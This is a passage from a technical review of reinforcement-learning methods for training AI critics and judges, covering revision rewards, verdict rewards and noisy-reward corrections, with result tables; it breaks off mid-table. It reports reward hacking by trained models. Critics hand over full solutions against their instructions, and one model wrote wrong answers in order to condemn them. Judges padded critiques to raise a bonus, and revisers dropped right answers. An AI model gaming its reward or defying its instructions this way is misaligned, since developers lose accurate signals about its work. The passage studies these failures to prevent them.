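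| Critic | Revised answers right, 3B | Verdicts right, 3B | Revised answers right, 7B | Verdicts right, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | – | 61.6% | – |
| SFT only | 53.3% | 68.3% | 63.4% | 71.9% |
| SFT, then revision reward with PPO | 55.4% | 67.0% | 65.5% | 71.9% |
| SFT, then revision reward with GRPO | 56.8% | 69.4% | 66.7% | 75.5% |
| SFT, then Critique-RL | 60.4% | 80.1% | 70.6% | 84.6% |

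The revision reward alone improved the revised answers by 2 to 3.5 points over SFT. It had little or no effect on verdicts, except for the 7B critic trained with GRPO. Critique-RL roughly doubled the 3.5-point gain. PPO did only slightly worse than GRPO here, which suggests the instability Xie and colleagues saw is not inevitable.

The larger starting model gained about as much from Critique-RL as the smaller one, 7.3 points compared with 7.1. The larger critic was paired with a larger reviser, so these figures don't measure how much a better critic would gain with the same reviser.

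Xi and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method for the 3B model:

| Version | Revised answers right, MATH | Verdicts right, MATH | Revised answers right, AQuA | Verdicts right, AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |
| No first stage | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| No second stage | 45.9% | 78.7% | 54.7% | 68.2% |
| Second stage without verdict reward or KL penalty | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
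| Second stage with change reward | 48.2% | 82.6% | 53.9% | 68.4% |
| Second stage with correction reward | 47.7% | 82.0% | 54.7% | 68.4% |

The clearest result is that the critic gets worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when the second stage uses the revision reward alone. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, verdict accuracy fell from 68.2 per cent after the first stage to 61.6 per cent. The order of the stages seems less important. Without the first stage, the critic still received a verdict reward during the second and lost only 1.0 point on MATH, even though it may have trained for half as long.

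The change reward subtracts the original answer's correctness, which does not depend on the critique, so its expected gradient is the same as the plain reward's. It should therefore do about as well, but it scored 2.8 points lower on AQuA. Since this gap is probably noise, other differences of that size in the table may also be due to chance.

When a critic is rewarded for successful revisions, its balance between missing errors and inventing them depends on how often the first answers are right and how the reviser reacts to criticism. For CriticGPT, the raters' rankings set the balance between missed and invented bugs.

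### How much the revision reward adds to a verdict reward

*RefCritic* begins with supervised training on about 10,000 critiques from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, filtered for correct verdicts. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, this training raised the verdict accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct from 51.8 to 80.6 per cent, but success after revision rose only from 14.5 to 15.0 per cent. The paper attributes the small gain to a critic that often reached correct verdicts through superficial reasoning and gave vague advice.

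The verdict figure probably overstates the critic's ability. The model's first answers were right only 14.4 per cent of the time, so a critic that called every answer wrong would score 85.6 per cent on a representative sample. The second starting model, a distilled version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, was right about half the time, which makes its verdict scores more informative. SFT raised those scores from 71.5 to 78.9 per cent. It had no clear effect on success after revision, which fell from 52.1 to 51.4 per cent in one of the paper's tables and rose from 50.0 to 51.3 per cent in another.

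Similarly, in RLHF, a reward model's test accuracy is a poor guide to how well an assistant will learn from it.

After supervised fine-tuning, the critic trained for 600 steps with a verdict reward, then for another 300 with a revision reward added. The revision reward is averaged over eight revisions, and the critic receives it only when it correctly judges an answer to be wrong. Approving a right answer therefore earns no revision reward, which removes one incentive to approve everything.

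The ablation for the Qwen model includes a run that continued with the verdict reward alone, a fair comparison for the extra training.

| Training after SFT | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Verdict reward, then more of the same | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Both rewards from the start | 19.5% | 21.4% | 54.3% |
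| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Adding the revision reward in the later steps improved success by 1.3 to 2.1 points over continuing with the verdict reward. The verdict reward alone accounted for about three quarters or more of the total gain over SFT. This is partly because, at test time, the model revises an answer only if the critic marks it wrong, so more accurate verdicts leave more correct answers unchanged.

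For the stronger DeepSeek model, adding the revision reward changed success by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points on the three tests, even with the additional steps. The revision reward may help less when the reviser can find a correction on its own. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only two models with one run each.

### Revisers that give up right answers

The damage to right answers depends on the reviser as well as the critic. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained the reviser rather than a critic. Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters answered closed-form questions in chemistry, biology and earth science. They then received a templated comment with no scientific content that opposed the answer, supported it or asked for a check, and had to decide whether to keep their answer. The experiment shows how the reviser can make a reward based on the revised answer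 go wrong.

In a comparison of several supervised versions, stronger SFT raised both corrections and unjustified changes, in which the model abandons a right answer for a wrong one. With the strongest SFT, unjustified changes outnumbered corrections. CTRL's supervised critic also increased both, by equal amounts. On average over the three tests, the main SFT run for the 4B model raised corrections from 0.3 to 1.2 per cent of questions and unjustified changes from 1.4 to 2.2 per cent. The 9B model did not follow this pattern, as its corrections stayed at 2.8 per cent and its unjustified changes fell from 2.7 to 2.1 per cent. One question is worth about half a percentage point on each test, so these differences amount to a few answers.

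In the 9B model, reinforcement learning with a reward for the final answer raised both corrections, to 3.9 per cent, and unjustified changes, to 3.7 per cent, which left almost no net gain. Xu and colleagues then based the reward on both the first and the revised answer. The final version of this reward is 1 for a correction, 0.6 for keeping a right answer, −0.1 for staying wrong and −1 for an unjustified change. With these weights, corrections rose to 7.3 per cent and unjustified changes fell to 2.2 per cent.

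This reward could encourage wrong first answers, because a model earns more by correcting a wrong first answer than by being right both times. Xu and colleagues limit the risk by applying the update mainly to the second answer. First-answer accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points in the 4B model and rose or stayed the same in the 9B model, so there is no clear sign that the models learned to exploit the reward.

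The paper's main results also include a separate model that chooses the final answer after the exchange. This selector raised the 9B average from 53.0 to 55.6 per cent. The untrained model averaged 45.4 per cent, so most of the total improvement came from reinforcement learning.

Xu and colleagues call an unjustified change "sycophancy", the usual name for a chat assistant's habit of agreeing with a user's false belief. When a critic's reward depends on the revised answer, a sycophantic reviser makes any unnecessary criticism more likely to lower that reward. If the reviser never changed its answer, all critiques of that answer would earn the same reward, and the critic would learn nothing.

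### Reinforcement learning without supervised critiques

CTRL, Critique-RL and RL4F all begin with supervised training on critiques. Polezhaev and colleagues skipped that stage when they trained Caddie, a critic that advises agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools. Caddie started as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, and received a reward of −1 whenever its advice broke the required format.

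During training, the agent stopped at a random point and the critic wrote up to 16 alternative pieces of advice. The frozen agent then continued from that point with each one, and the critic's reward was the agent's success at the end. The table gives success rates for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The team trained a separate critic for each column.

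| Source of advice | MuSiQue, passages supplied | MuSiQue, Wikipedia search | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 10.4% | 23.8% |
| Starting model | 23.3% | 16.1% | 20.2% |
| Trained critic | 46.9% | 21.1% | 49.7% |

Supervised critiques are therefore not always necessary. The usefulness of the starting model's advice also poorly predicted the gain from reinforcement learning. The advice did not help at all on ALFWorld, where the gain was largest. These results do not contradict the failure of PPO without SFT in chat assistants, because this starting model had already learned to follow instructions and its advice needed only two short sections. Polezhaev and colleagues did not try adding supervised critiques, which might have improved the critic further.

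They also tested several versions of the reward on MuSiQue:

- **Five continuations instead of one.** Averaging five outcomes made the validation curve smoother after about 1,000 steps, but final performance was similar.
- **Comparison with no advice.** This version subtracts the agent's average success without advice in place of the group mean. It improved quickly at first and later fell behind. One possible reason is that once most advice helps, even the weaker advice in a group gets a positive advantage.
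- **Shared random numbers.** The agent continues once with the advice and once without it, using the same random numbers for both, and the reward is the difference in outcome. The curve rose earlier than the others.

The curves come from only 20 validation tasks and have no error bars, so they do not establish which version is best. The result for five continuations is the most informative because the team also checked it on the full validation set. In the earlier example, five revisions would reduce the variance of a critique's reward more than fourfold. Using five continuations made little difference, which suggests that noise in individual outcomes was not the main obstacle here. Single continuations also take a fifth as much computation.

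The reward depends heavily on the model that receives the advice. The team trained the agent until its success rate on MuSiQue with supplied passages levelled off at 49.7 per cent. The critic trained with the original agent then added only 2.0 points, while a new critic trained with the improved agent added 13.9. With Wikipedia search, the older critic added slightly more than the new one, 4.8 points compared with 3.7. A critic can therefore become less useful as the agent changes, much as an RLHF reward model can become less accurate as the assistant changes.

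### Critics that solve the problem themselves

The most serious systematic error in this reward is that it favors critics that give the reviser the solution. If a critic writes out a complete correct solution and the reviser copies it, the critic receives a reward of 1 every time. Good advice that leaves some work to the reviser succeeds less often, so it receives less reward. More revisions cannot correct this error. In mathematics, Polezhaev and colleagues saw the critic increasingly supply whole solutions after a few hundred training steps.

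Suppose that good advice leads to a correct revision 30 per cent of the time, and that the critic can solve the problem itself in 40 per cent of attempts. Giving advice earns an average reward of 0.3, while writing out a solution for the answering model to copy earns 0.4. Training can raise the 0.4 further by making correct solutions more likely. The critic ends up as a second answering model, limited by its own ability to solve the problem, and its text may be of little use for understanding what was wrong with the first answer.

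Developers have used instructions and filters to try to stop critics from giving away the answer. Xie and colleagues tell their critic not to give direct solutions, and *RefCritic* filters out critiques that might reveal the answer from its supervised training data. Neither step changes the critic's incentive during reinforcement learning. Polezhaev and colleagues recommend their method for tasks in which the agent still has to gather information, so that the critic cannot know the full solution. This safeguard stops helping once the agent has gathered that information. In several of their published examples, the critic gives the final answer or the exact function call to make, although its instructions forbid completing the task.

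When a critic writes the solution into its critique, the final answers really do improve, so testing them would not reveal the problem. By contrast, a separate measure of quality can reveal when an RLHF assistant over-optimises its reward model. To detect the problem in a critic, a developer would have to read the critiques, or check whether they still help when a filter removes any solution they contain. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* replaces the correctness check with preferences between revised answers, but a critic can still earn a high reward by writing the preferred answer itself.

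## Critics and judges rewarded for the right verdict

Rewarding a critic for the right verdict doesn't require a reviser, so the reward takes little compute and doesn't depend on whether a reviser happens to succeed. But a verdict usually has only two possible values, and a critic can give the right one without having found any error.

### How often a guess earns the reward

Suppose a critic writes 100 critiques of wrong answers. In 40 of them, it finds the real error and calls the answer wrong. In the other 60, its reasons are unsound and its verdict is random, so about 30 also call the answer wrong. The verdict reward then goes to about 70 critiques, of which about 30, or 43 per cent, are unsound.

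If a share s of the critiques is sound and the rest are guesses, the unsound share of the rewarded critiques is

$$\frac{1-s}{1+s}$$

Lucky guesses make up 67 per cent of the rewarded critiques for a critic that starts with 20 per cent good critiques, and 98 per cent for one that starts with 1 per cent. By the rough signal-to-noise calculation used earlier for random errors, the stronger critic needs about 6 times as many critiques to learn from as it would without lucky guesses, and the weaker one about 100 times as many.

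Training can still work because guesses are often wrong. In the example, GRPO gives each right verdict an advantage of about +0.65 and each wrong one about −1.53. Sound critiques always reach the right verdict, so they always get +0.65, while guesses average −0.44.

That average assumes that the guesses are random. A critic that invents a flaw in every answer loses reward only when the answer is right.

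Lucky verdicts, where a judge reaches the right verdict with a flawed critique, are common. Wang and colleagues measured how often existing judges produce them before rewarding judges partly for agreeing with human critiques. The first two columns below come from their results on HelpSteer3. The last column is calculated from those two, assuming that every wrong verdict comes with a flawed critique, which the paper found to be nearly true.

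| Judge | Verdicts right | Right verdicts with a flawed critique | Flawed critiques with a right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 7B | 65.0% | 44.2% | about 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 26.1% | about 54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 33.6% | about 58% |

A flawed critique therefore leads to the right verdict about half the time, much as in the coin-toss example. The paper counts a critique as flawed if it overlaps too little with a person's critique, even if it names a real fault that the person didn't, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

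The same team found that right answers to mathematics problems rarely came with invalid reasoning, because a number is much harder to guess than a verdict. This problem therefore affects an assistant trained on final answers less than it affects a critic. In RLHF, the reward model scores the whole response, so the assistant has no short verdict to guess, although the scores can be wrong for other reasons.

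### Gains from the verdict alone

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues at Meta, 2025) trained judges to compare two answers and name the better one, using GRPO with a simple reward for the correct verdict. The training set had 22,000 pairs and no human preferences. For most pairs, a language model altered the user's instruction and answered the altered version, and that answer was labelled the worse one. Some of these labels are probably wrong, which adds to the reward error from lucky guesses.

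The judges improved anyway. The table averages their scores on six sets of test comparisons. On two of the six, a verdict counts only if it stays right when the order of the answers is swapped.

| Training | Llama, 8B | Llama, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.5% | 64.6% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 55.4% | 67.6% |
| Preference training on the same pairs (EvalPlanner) | 55.9% | 72.3% |
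| GRPO with a verdict reward (J1) | 61.5% | 74.1% |

The smaller model gained 12.0 points and the larger one 9.5. Each made about a quarter fewer errors than before, so the noisy reward worked about equally well for both starting models.

*Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) used PPO to train a reasoning model to judge solutions to competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 62.5 to 94.5 per cent. Shi and Jin chose the checkpoint using the same problems, so the final figure may be slightly too high. On AIME 2025, which they did not use to choose the checkpoint, a majority vote over many verdicts reached about 96 per cent accuracy. The solving model was right on only about 54 per cent of those problems, so approving every solution would have scored far worse.

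Voting over 64 verdicts raised accuracy on AIME 2024 to 97.5 per cent. More than half of the critic's errors therefore varied between attempts, and it made the rest consistently.

Verdict training can also improve the reasons a critic gives. Human experts found that Heimdall detected most of the flaws in a set of difficult proofs, although it had trained only on problems with a definite final answer. It could not have located those flaws by guessing between two verdicts.

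However, a critic can reach a sound verdict without explaining the error. J1's judges learned to write their own reference answer and compare both responses with it. Heimdall sometimes checked whether a result satisfied the conditions in the problem. These are reliable ways to judge an answer, but they may show the person who wrote it little about where it went wrong.

### Whether the critic needs supervised critiques first

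Neither study trained its model on supervised critiques, so neither compared the same reinforcement learning with and without them. J1 did beat a model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, but those examples were not specifically about judging. This shows that reinforcement learning can do better than one kind of SFT, but it doesn't test whether SFT is useful preparation for reinforcement learning.

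Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, did begin with supervised training on critiques. They started mainly from Qwen2.5 base models without instruction tuning, which often left out the verdict needed to compute the reward and reasoned poorly in their critiques. The team therefore collected 1,885 critiques from GPT-5 and kept the 1,339 that had the right format and the right verdict. This filter can also keep critiques whose verdict was a lucky guess, though GPT-5 probably makes few such guesses on these problems.

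The team did not test training without this stage. J1 and Heimdall suggest that a model which already follows instructions or reasons at length can skip it, as Caddie did when trained with a revision reward. Base models probably need it more, if only to learn the format.

After SFT, the model writes several answers to each mathematics problem, which the paper calls a first-order rollout. It then writes several critiques of some of those answers, called the second-order rollout. GRPO updates the model on both. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and a right verdict earns 0.7. The team compared this joint training with training on critiques alone, and tested the critics on equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

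The last column estimates how many right verdicts after joint training were due to chance, assuming that sound critiques always give the right verdict and that the verdicts of all other critiques are random.

| Starting model | Verdicts right, critiques only | Verdicts right, joint training | Estimated lucky share, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 57.0% | 59.6% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 63.4% | 65.6% | 52% |
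| Qwen2.5, 7B | 73.8% | 78.6% | 27% |

The same rule therefore gives a weaker model a much noisier reward. A better starting model writes sound critiques more often, and a larger share of its rewards goes to them.

Joint training also improved the answers. The 7B model solved 41.6 per cent of problems after SFT, 48.3 per cent after training on critiques alone, 56.7 per cent after training on answers alone and 59.3 per cent after training on both. All the runs used the same problems, but joint training needs more computation and converges more slowly. The paper gives no verdict scores for the models before reinforcement learning, so it does not show how much that training improved their verdicts.

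### Keeping right and wrong answers in balance

Early in training, only about 10 per cent of the 7B model's answers were right, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have been right about 90 per cent of the time. To stop a critic from scoring well this way, Yang and colleagues keep one right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. They discard problems whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong.

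They tested the filter against two alternatives with the 7B model. With answers drawn at random, the model got 74.9 per cent of verdicts right, compared with 78.6 per cent with the filter. The second alternative also used random answers but gave a larger reward for correctly judging the rarer kind. When 10 per cent of answers are right, the reward is 3.5 for recognising a right answer and 0.39 for recognising a wrong one, so calling everything right gets the same average reward as calling everything wrong. This version got 77.4 per cent of verdicts right, closing about two thirds of the gap between random answers and the filter.

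Shi and Jin use a similar filter for Heimdall. Accuracy was lower without it, and the gap grew during training. They argue that without the filter, a critic can learn to recognise hard problems and call the solutions wrong without checking them. Such verdicts would be right more than half the time, so the reward error is systematic.

Unequal rewards also shift a critic's verdicts when it is unsure. Yang and colleagues rewarded a critic with 0.8 for recognising a wrong answer and 0.6 for recognising a right one. To maximise its average reward, a critic should then approve an answer only if the chance that it is right exceeds 57 per cent. With the two rewards swapped, the threshold is 43 per cent. As expected, the first version approved fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, and the second approved more of both.

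A more serious failure occurred when the model trained only on critiques of answers it was still writing itself. It began to write wrong answers and call them all wrong, which easily earned the verdict reward. Yang and colleagues describe the wrong answers as deliberate, but the update used only the critiques, so it never directly rewarded a wrong answer. Training on critiques may instead have damaged the model's answers by accident, which made "wrong" a safer verdict and reinforced the habit of giving it.

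Having the model critique a fixed, balanced set of prewritten answers avoided the problem. In joint training, which also rewarded right answers, fresh answers worked better than fixed ones. RLHF assistants normally get their prompts from a dataset, so they can't make their own task easier in a similar way.

### Making lucky verdicts less profitable

Yang and colleagues added a bonus to the verdict reward to separate sound critiques from lucky ones. The same model samples one revision of the answer. If the revision is correct, the reward increases by 0.7 when the critique judged the original answer wrong, and by 0.1 when it judged the original right.

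| Original answer | Critic's verdict | Reward if the revision is right | Reward if the revision is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right | Right | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.7 | 0 |

Suppose a sound critique leads to a repair 30 per cent of the time and a lucky one 15 per cent of the time. The sound critique then gets an average reward of 0.91 and the lucky one about 0.81, whereas both would get 0.7 from the verdict reward alone.

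The extra term has a weakness, because a false alarm earns 0.7 if the model keeps its right answer, almost as much as the 0.8 for approving it. If criticism spoils 15 per cent of right answers and repairs 15 per cent of wrong ones, the critic earns the most reward by approving an answer only when it is about 80 per cent sure the answer is right. The 7B model still gave better verdicts and better answers with the extra term, in both joint and critique-only training. The paper shows these gains in charts but does not state their size.

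J1 includes a correction that takes less compute and needs no revision. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and earns the reward only if both verdicts are right. A judge that always picks the first answer earns nothing, and one that guesses independently in each order earns the reward a quarter of the time instead of half. If the judge reasons soundly about the same 40 of 100 pairs in both orders and guesses on the rest, the share of its rewards that come from guessing falls from 43 to 27 per cent.

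For the 8B judge, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 39.1 to 43.9 per cent on one test and from 42.0 to 45.4 per cent on another. Accuracy in a single order hardly changed on the first test, so the main benefit was consistency.

In another J1 experiment, Whitehouse and colleagues gave wrong verdicts a negative reward instead of 0. GRPO's normalisation should cancel this change, yet the score on the second test rose by 2.9 points, which may be due to chance. The 3.4-point gain from the two-order reward on that test could therefore be noise too. The result on the first test is more reliable because that test has more than 12,000 pairs, compared with 350 in the second.

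### Rewarding the critique itself

Wang and colleagues address the problem more directly with a bonus for overlap with a human critique. A critic that guesses the right verdict but gives irrelevant reasons does not get the bonus, and neither does one whose verdict is wrong. When the team removed the requirement for a right verdict, average accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and critique scores stopped improving late in training.

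The judges also learned to exploit the bonus. The first version measured recall, the share of the person's points that the critique covered. Judges listed as many points as possible, which raised the reward but lowered their benchmark scores. The team switched to F1, which also penalises points the person did not make. In long runs, critiques still became extremely long and repeated the same point, and the bonus rose while verdicts got worse. The team then told the scoring model to check for repetition first. The gold-reward experiments showed the same pattern.

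When only half of the training pairs had human critiques, giving the bonus on that half and rewarding only the verdict on the other half produced worse results than rewarding only the verdict throughout. Wang and colleagues attribute this to conflicting rewards. Using a reward model to predict the missing bonuses raised average accuracy from 53.5 to 55.5 per cent for a Qwen judge and from 61.7 to 63.6 per cent for a Llama judge.

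The team also tried using the reward model's score alone on that half, without checking the verdict. The Qwen judge did slightly better, at 55.8 per cent, but the Llama judge fell to 61.4 per cent. Its score on one benchmark, RewardBench 2, dropped from 52.0 to 35.6 per cent. Checking the verdict can limit the damage from an unreliable reward model, even though the verdict is a crude measure of a critique's quality.

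### A second checker for the named flaws

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a second model to check the critic's claims. Their critic, which they call a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored the training proofs by the same rules. The first version of the reward was

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)$$

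where s′ is the verifier's score and s the expert's, and the format term is 1 if the output has the required parts. Partial credit makes guessing easier, because a verifier that gives every proof 0.5 never earns less than 0.5. The team also points out that a verifier can earn the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws.

To train the second checker, experts scored the verifier's analyses on the same three-point scale, based on whether the flaws it named were real and whether they justified its score. The checker learned to predict these ratings, and the team multiplied the checker's score into the verifier's reward, so a right score with entirely invented flaws can earn nothing. Yang and colleagues add the reward terms instead, so a correct verdict always receives 0.7, even if it was a lucky guess.

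The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. If each analysis received one of the three ratings, the share with any fault fell from 15–30 per cent to 4–8 per cent. But the second checker rated the analyses, and training had rewarded the verifier for high ratings from that checker. Some of the measured improvement may therefore reflect flaws that the checker doesn't detect.

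The second checker's training reward also depends only on its score, so it could also be rewarded for lucky guesses. Shao and colleagues argue that its task is easier, because checking a named flaw takes less work than finding one. But in Wang and colleagues' test on 49 critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged only 73 per cent correctly with instructions alone and no such training.

The DeepSeek team later used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the checker votes on every analysis that reports a flaw. A proof gets a low score only if the checker confirms enough of these analyses. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure completely replaced human labelling. The paper says that the labels agreed well with expert judgement but gives no agreement rate.

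Better evidence comes from the proof-writing model, which was trained with the verifier as its reward. Experts judged that this model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which suggests that the verifier was a reliable reward. However, the team did not train a proof writer without the second checker, so the checker's contribution to this result is unknown.

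The proof writer also assesses its own proofs, which could have led to the failure that Yang and colleagues saw. Its reward weights the proof at 0.76 and the self-assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof with an honest assessment therefore receives at most 0.24, so the reward does not favor writing bad proofs in order to condemn them.

### How much a cleaner reward adds

Wang and colleagues' 7B judge provides the most direct comparison between a noisy verdict reward and a cleaner one. The noisy reward alone raised the judge's average accuracy by more than 9 points from 52.1 per cent, about five sixths of the total improvement. Adding the bonus raised it by a further 1.9 points.

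The bonus improved the judges' critiques more clearly than their verdicts. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using only the critiques, 87.2 per cent of the programs passed their tests with critiques from the judge trained with the bonus, compared with 82.3 per cent with critiques from the verdict-only judge. In DeepSeekMath-V2, too, the analyses improved but score accuracy did not change. A developer who needs only a judge's verdict may therefore gain little from a cleaner reward, while one who wants people or models to act on the critique has more reason to use one. The cleaner reward also slows training, with each step taking about 26 per cent longer in Wang and colleagues' 7B run.

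A weak starting model should benefit most from the added revision, because more of its right verdicts are lucky, but there is little evidence on this. Yang and colleagues tested the revision only on their 7B model, where perhaps a quarter to a third of right verdicts were lucky. Their 1.5B model would have been a stronger test, because about 70 per cent of its right verdicts were lucky.

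## Tests of methods for correcting unreliable rewards

If two training runs start from the same model and differ only in how the developer corrected the reward, a better result from one is evidence that reward errors were limiting the model's performance. The cleaner verdict rewards for critics gave some evidence of this. But a correction often also changes something else, such as the size of the updates or the choice of training examples, which may account for part of the gain. The models trained in the papers discussed here are assistants, mathematics models and programming models, not critics.

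### Correcting for known error rates

The simplest correction applies when a developer knows how often a right-or-wrong reward makes mistakes. With a false-positive rate a and a false-negative rate b, Cai and colleagues replace the observed reward r̃ with

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - a}{1-a-b}$$

This method is called the backward correction. If a is 0.1 and b is 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a reward of 0 becomes −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. A good critique gets the higher value 80 per cent of the time, so it averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A bad critique averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Both averages match the accurate reward, so the corrected reward is unbiased.

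However, the correction increases the variance, which roughly doubles for a good critique, from 0.16 to 0.33. If both error rates were 0.4, the correction would change a reward of 1 to 3 and a reward of 0 to −2, and the variance would rise from 0.24 to 6.

The correction increases the noise by the same factor as the reward gap between good and bad critiques, so the reward is no more informative and estimating the gradient takes about as many critiques as before. The correction helps more under a KL penalty, because restoring the reward gap to 1 also restores the optimum that an accurate reward would give.

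Cai and colleagues also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate, b. It gives rewarded outputs a weight of b (0.2 in the example) and all others a weight of b − 1 (−0.8). A good critique then averages 0 and a bad one −0.7. These weights equal the observed reward minus 0.8, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient, so on average the forward correction changes the model in the same direction as the uncorrected reward.

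GRPO's normalisation would cancel either correction, so the team skips it and feeds the corrected values directly into GRPO's objective. When all eight outputs in a group get a reward of 0, ordinary GRPO makes no reward-based update, but the forward correction gives each output a weight of −0.8. Any gain could therefore come from skipping normalisation rather than from correcting for reward errors. A control run that skipped normalisation without using error rates would separate these two explanations.

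In tests with injected errors at these rates, both corrections beat uncorrected training and came close to training with accurate rewards. The team also tested the forward correction on the natural errors of a rule-based checker, which rejects some correct answers because of their format. They estimated b by having a small language model recheck a random sample of the rejected answers. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 answers, and the model rechecks a tenth of the other 700 and overturns five rejections. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated 50 wrongly rejected answers out of 350 correct ones, so b is about 14 per cent.

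The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.3% | 45.2% | 12.6% | 25.2% |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6% | 50.8% | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Language model as judge | 27.0% | 49.6% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Checker, with overturned rejections rewarded | 30.1% | 51.2% | 14.1% | 39.3% |
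| Checker, with forward correction | 33.7% | 53.2% | 17.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the result with the checker alone. Rewarding the overturned answers corrects the same errors more directly, but it lowered the average for three of the four models. The small model may have overturned some rejections wrongly, and the forward correction may have helped for a reason unrelated to false negatives, such as the missing normalisation.

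### Errors that one rate cannot describe

Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction and four other algorithms on mathematics problems. Half of the problems had a wrong reference answer that stayed the same throughout training. The forward correction was given the true error rates, so poor estimates could not have hurt its performance. The other algorithms were not designed specifically for wrong labels. Dr. GRPO removes a bias in GRPO's loss, and truncated importance sampling (TIS) corrects for a mismatch between the generation and training stages. DAPO skips groups whose rewards are all equal and changes the clipping limits, while SAPO adapts the clipping during training.

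None of the five algorithms beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on every benchmark, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct answers. The 2-point criterion is strict, since an algorithm could do much better on one benchmark and still fail it, but none of the five solved more problems than plain GRPO when given several attempts either.

The forward correction fails here because it still favors answers that match wrong references. With half of the references wrong, b is about 0.5 on average, so rewarded outputs get a weight of 0.5 and the others −0.5. On a question with a wrong reference, the right answer always gets −0.5 and the wrong answer that matches the reference gets 0.5. To prevent this, the developer would need to know which questions have wrong references, and could then relabel or drop them.

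Cai and colleagues had more success with errors that varied more mildly. They set a to 0.2 throughout, and b to 0.05 for answers in a standard format and 0.45 for riskier formats, such as decimals. Because a + b was at most 0.65, right answers still received higher rewards than wrong ones on average, whatever their format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 17.6 per cent without a correction, 31.2 with the backward correction and 31.9 with the forward one. The uncorrected score is surprisingly low, below the untrained model's 20.3 per cent. In theory, these errors should only slow learning, so instability in that run may have exaggerated the benefit of the corrections.

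Natural errors seem closer to the harder case. On the original BIRD database questions, correcting the labels worked far better than adjusting the algorithm. Models trained with the forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected labels and did not consistently improve on plain GRPO.

### Using a few clean labels to correct many noisy ones

Experts can rarely check a whole dataset, but they may be able to check a small part of it. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use such a sample to estimate separate error rates for each remaining label. Each label marks a single response as good or bad. The method has five steps:

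1. Experts provide clean labels for a small share of the responses, 5 per cent in the main experiments.
2. A small network reads each of the other responses and estimates the two error rates, a(x) and b(x), for its label.
3. The backward formula combines these rates with the noisy label to give an estimate of the true label.
4. Optimal transport, a way of finding the cheapest match between two sets of points, matches the estimated labels to the clean ones. A match costs more if the labels differ or if the responses have different meanings. The network adjusts its error rates to lower the total cost.
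5. The reward model trains on the noisy labels with a loss that allows for the estimated error rates.

Write ℓ₁ for the usual loss if the response is good and ℓ₀ for the loss if it is bad. For a response labelled good, the corrected loss is

$$\tilde\ell_1 = \frac{(1-a)\,\ell_1 - b\,\ell_0}{1-a-b}$$

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the corrected loss for a response labelled good is about 1.29ℓ₁ − 0.29ℓ₀. The formula for a response labelled bad swaps ℓ₁ with ℓ₀ and a with b. If the estimated rates are right and a + b is below 1 for every response, the average corrected loss equals the loss on the true labels.

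Pan and colleagues started from labels they treated as clean and flipped some of them, with a probability that depended on how another reward model scored the response. They trained several reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety judgements, then used GRPO to train two policy models against each one. The table shows safety scores on three sets of harmful requests (HarmBench, FFT and DAN), based on whether another language model judged each response safe. The naive reward model makes no correction for noise. FasTEN and TrainRef use clean labels to correct for it, while NDX and SelectiveRM do so without them.

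| Reward model | Qwen3-8B, HarmBench | Qwen3-8B, FFT | Qwen3-8B, DAN | Llama 3.1 8B, HarmBench | Llama 3.1 8B, FFT | Llama 3.1 8B, DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
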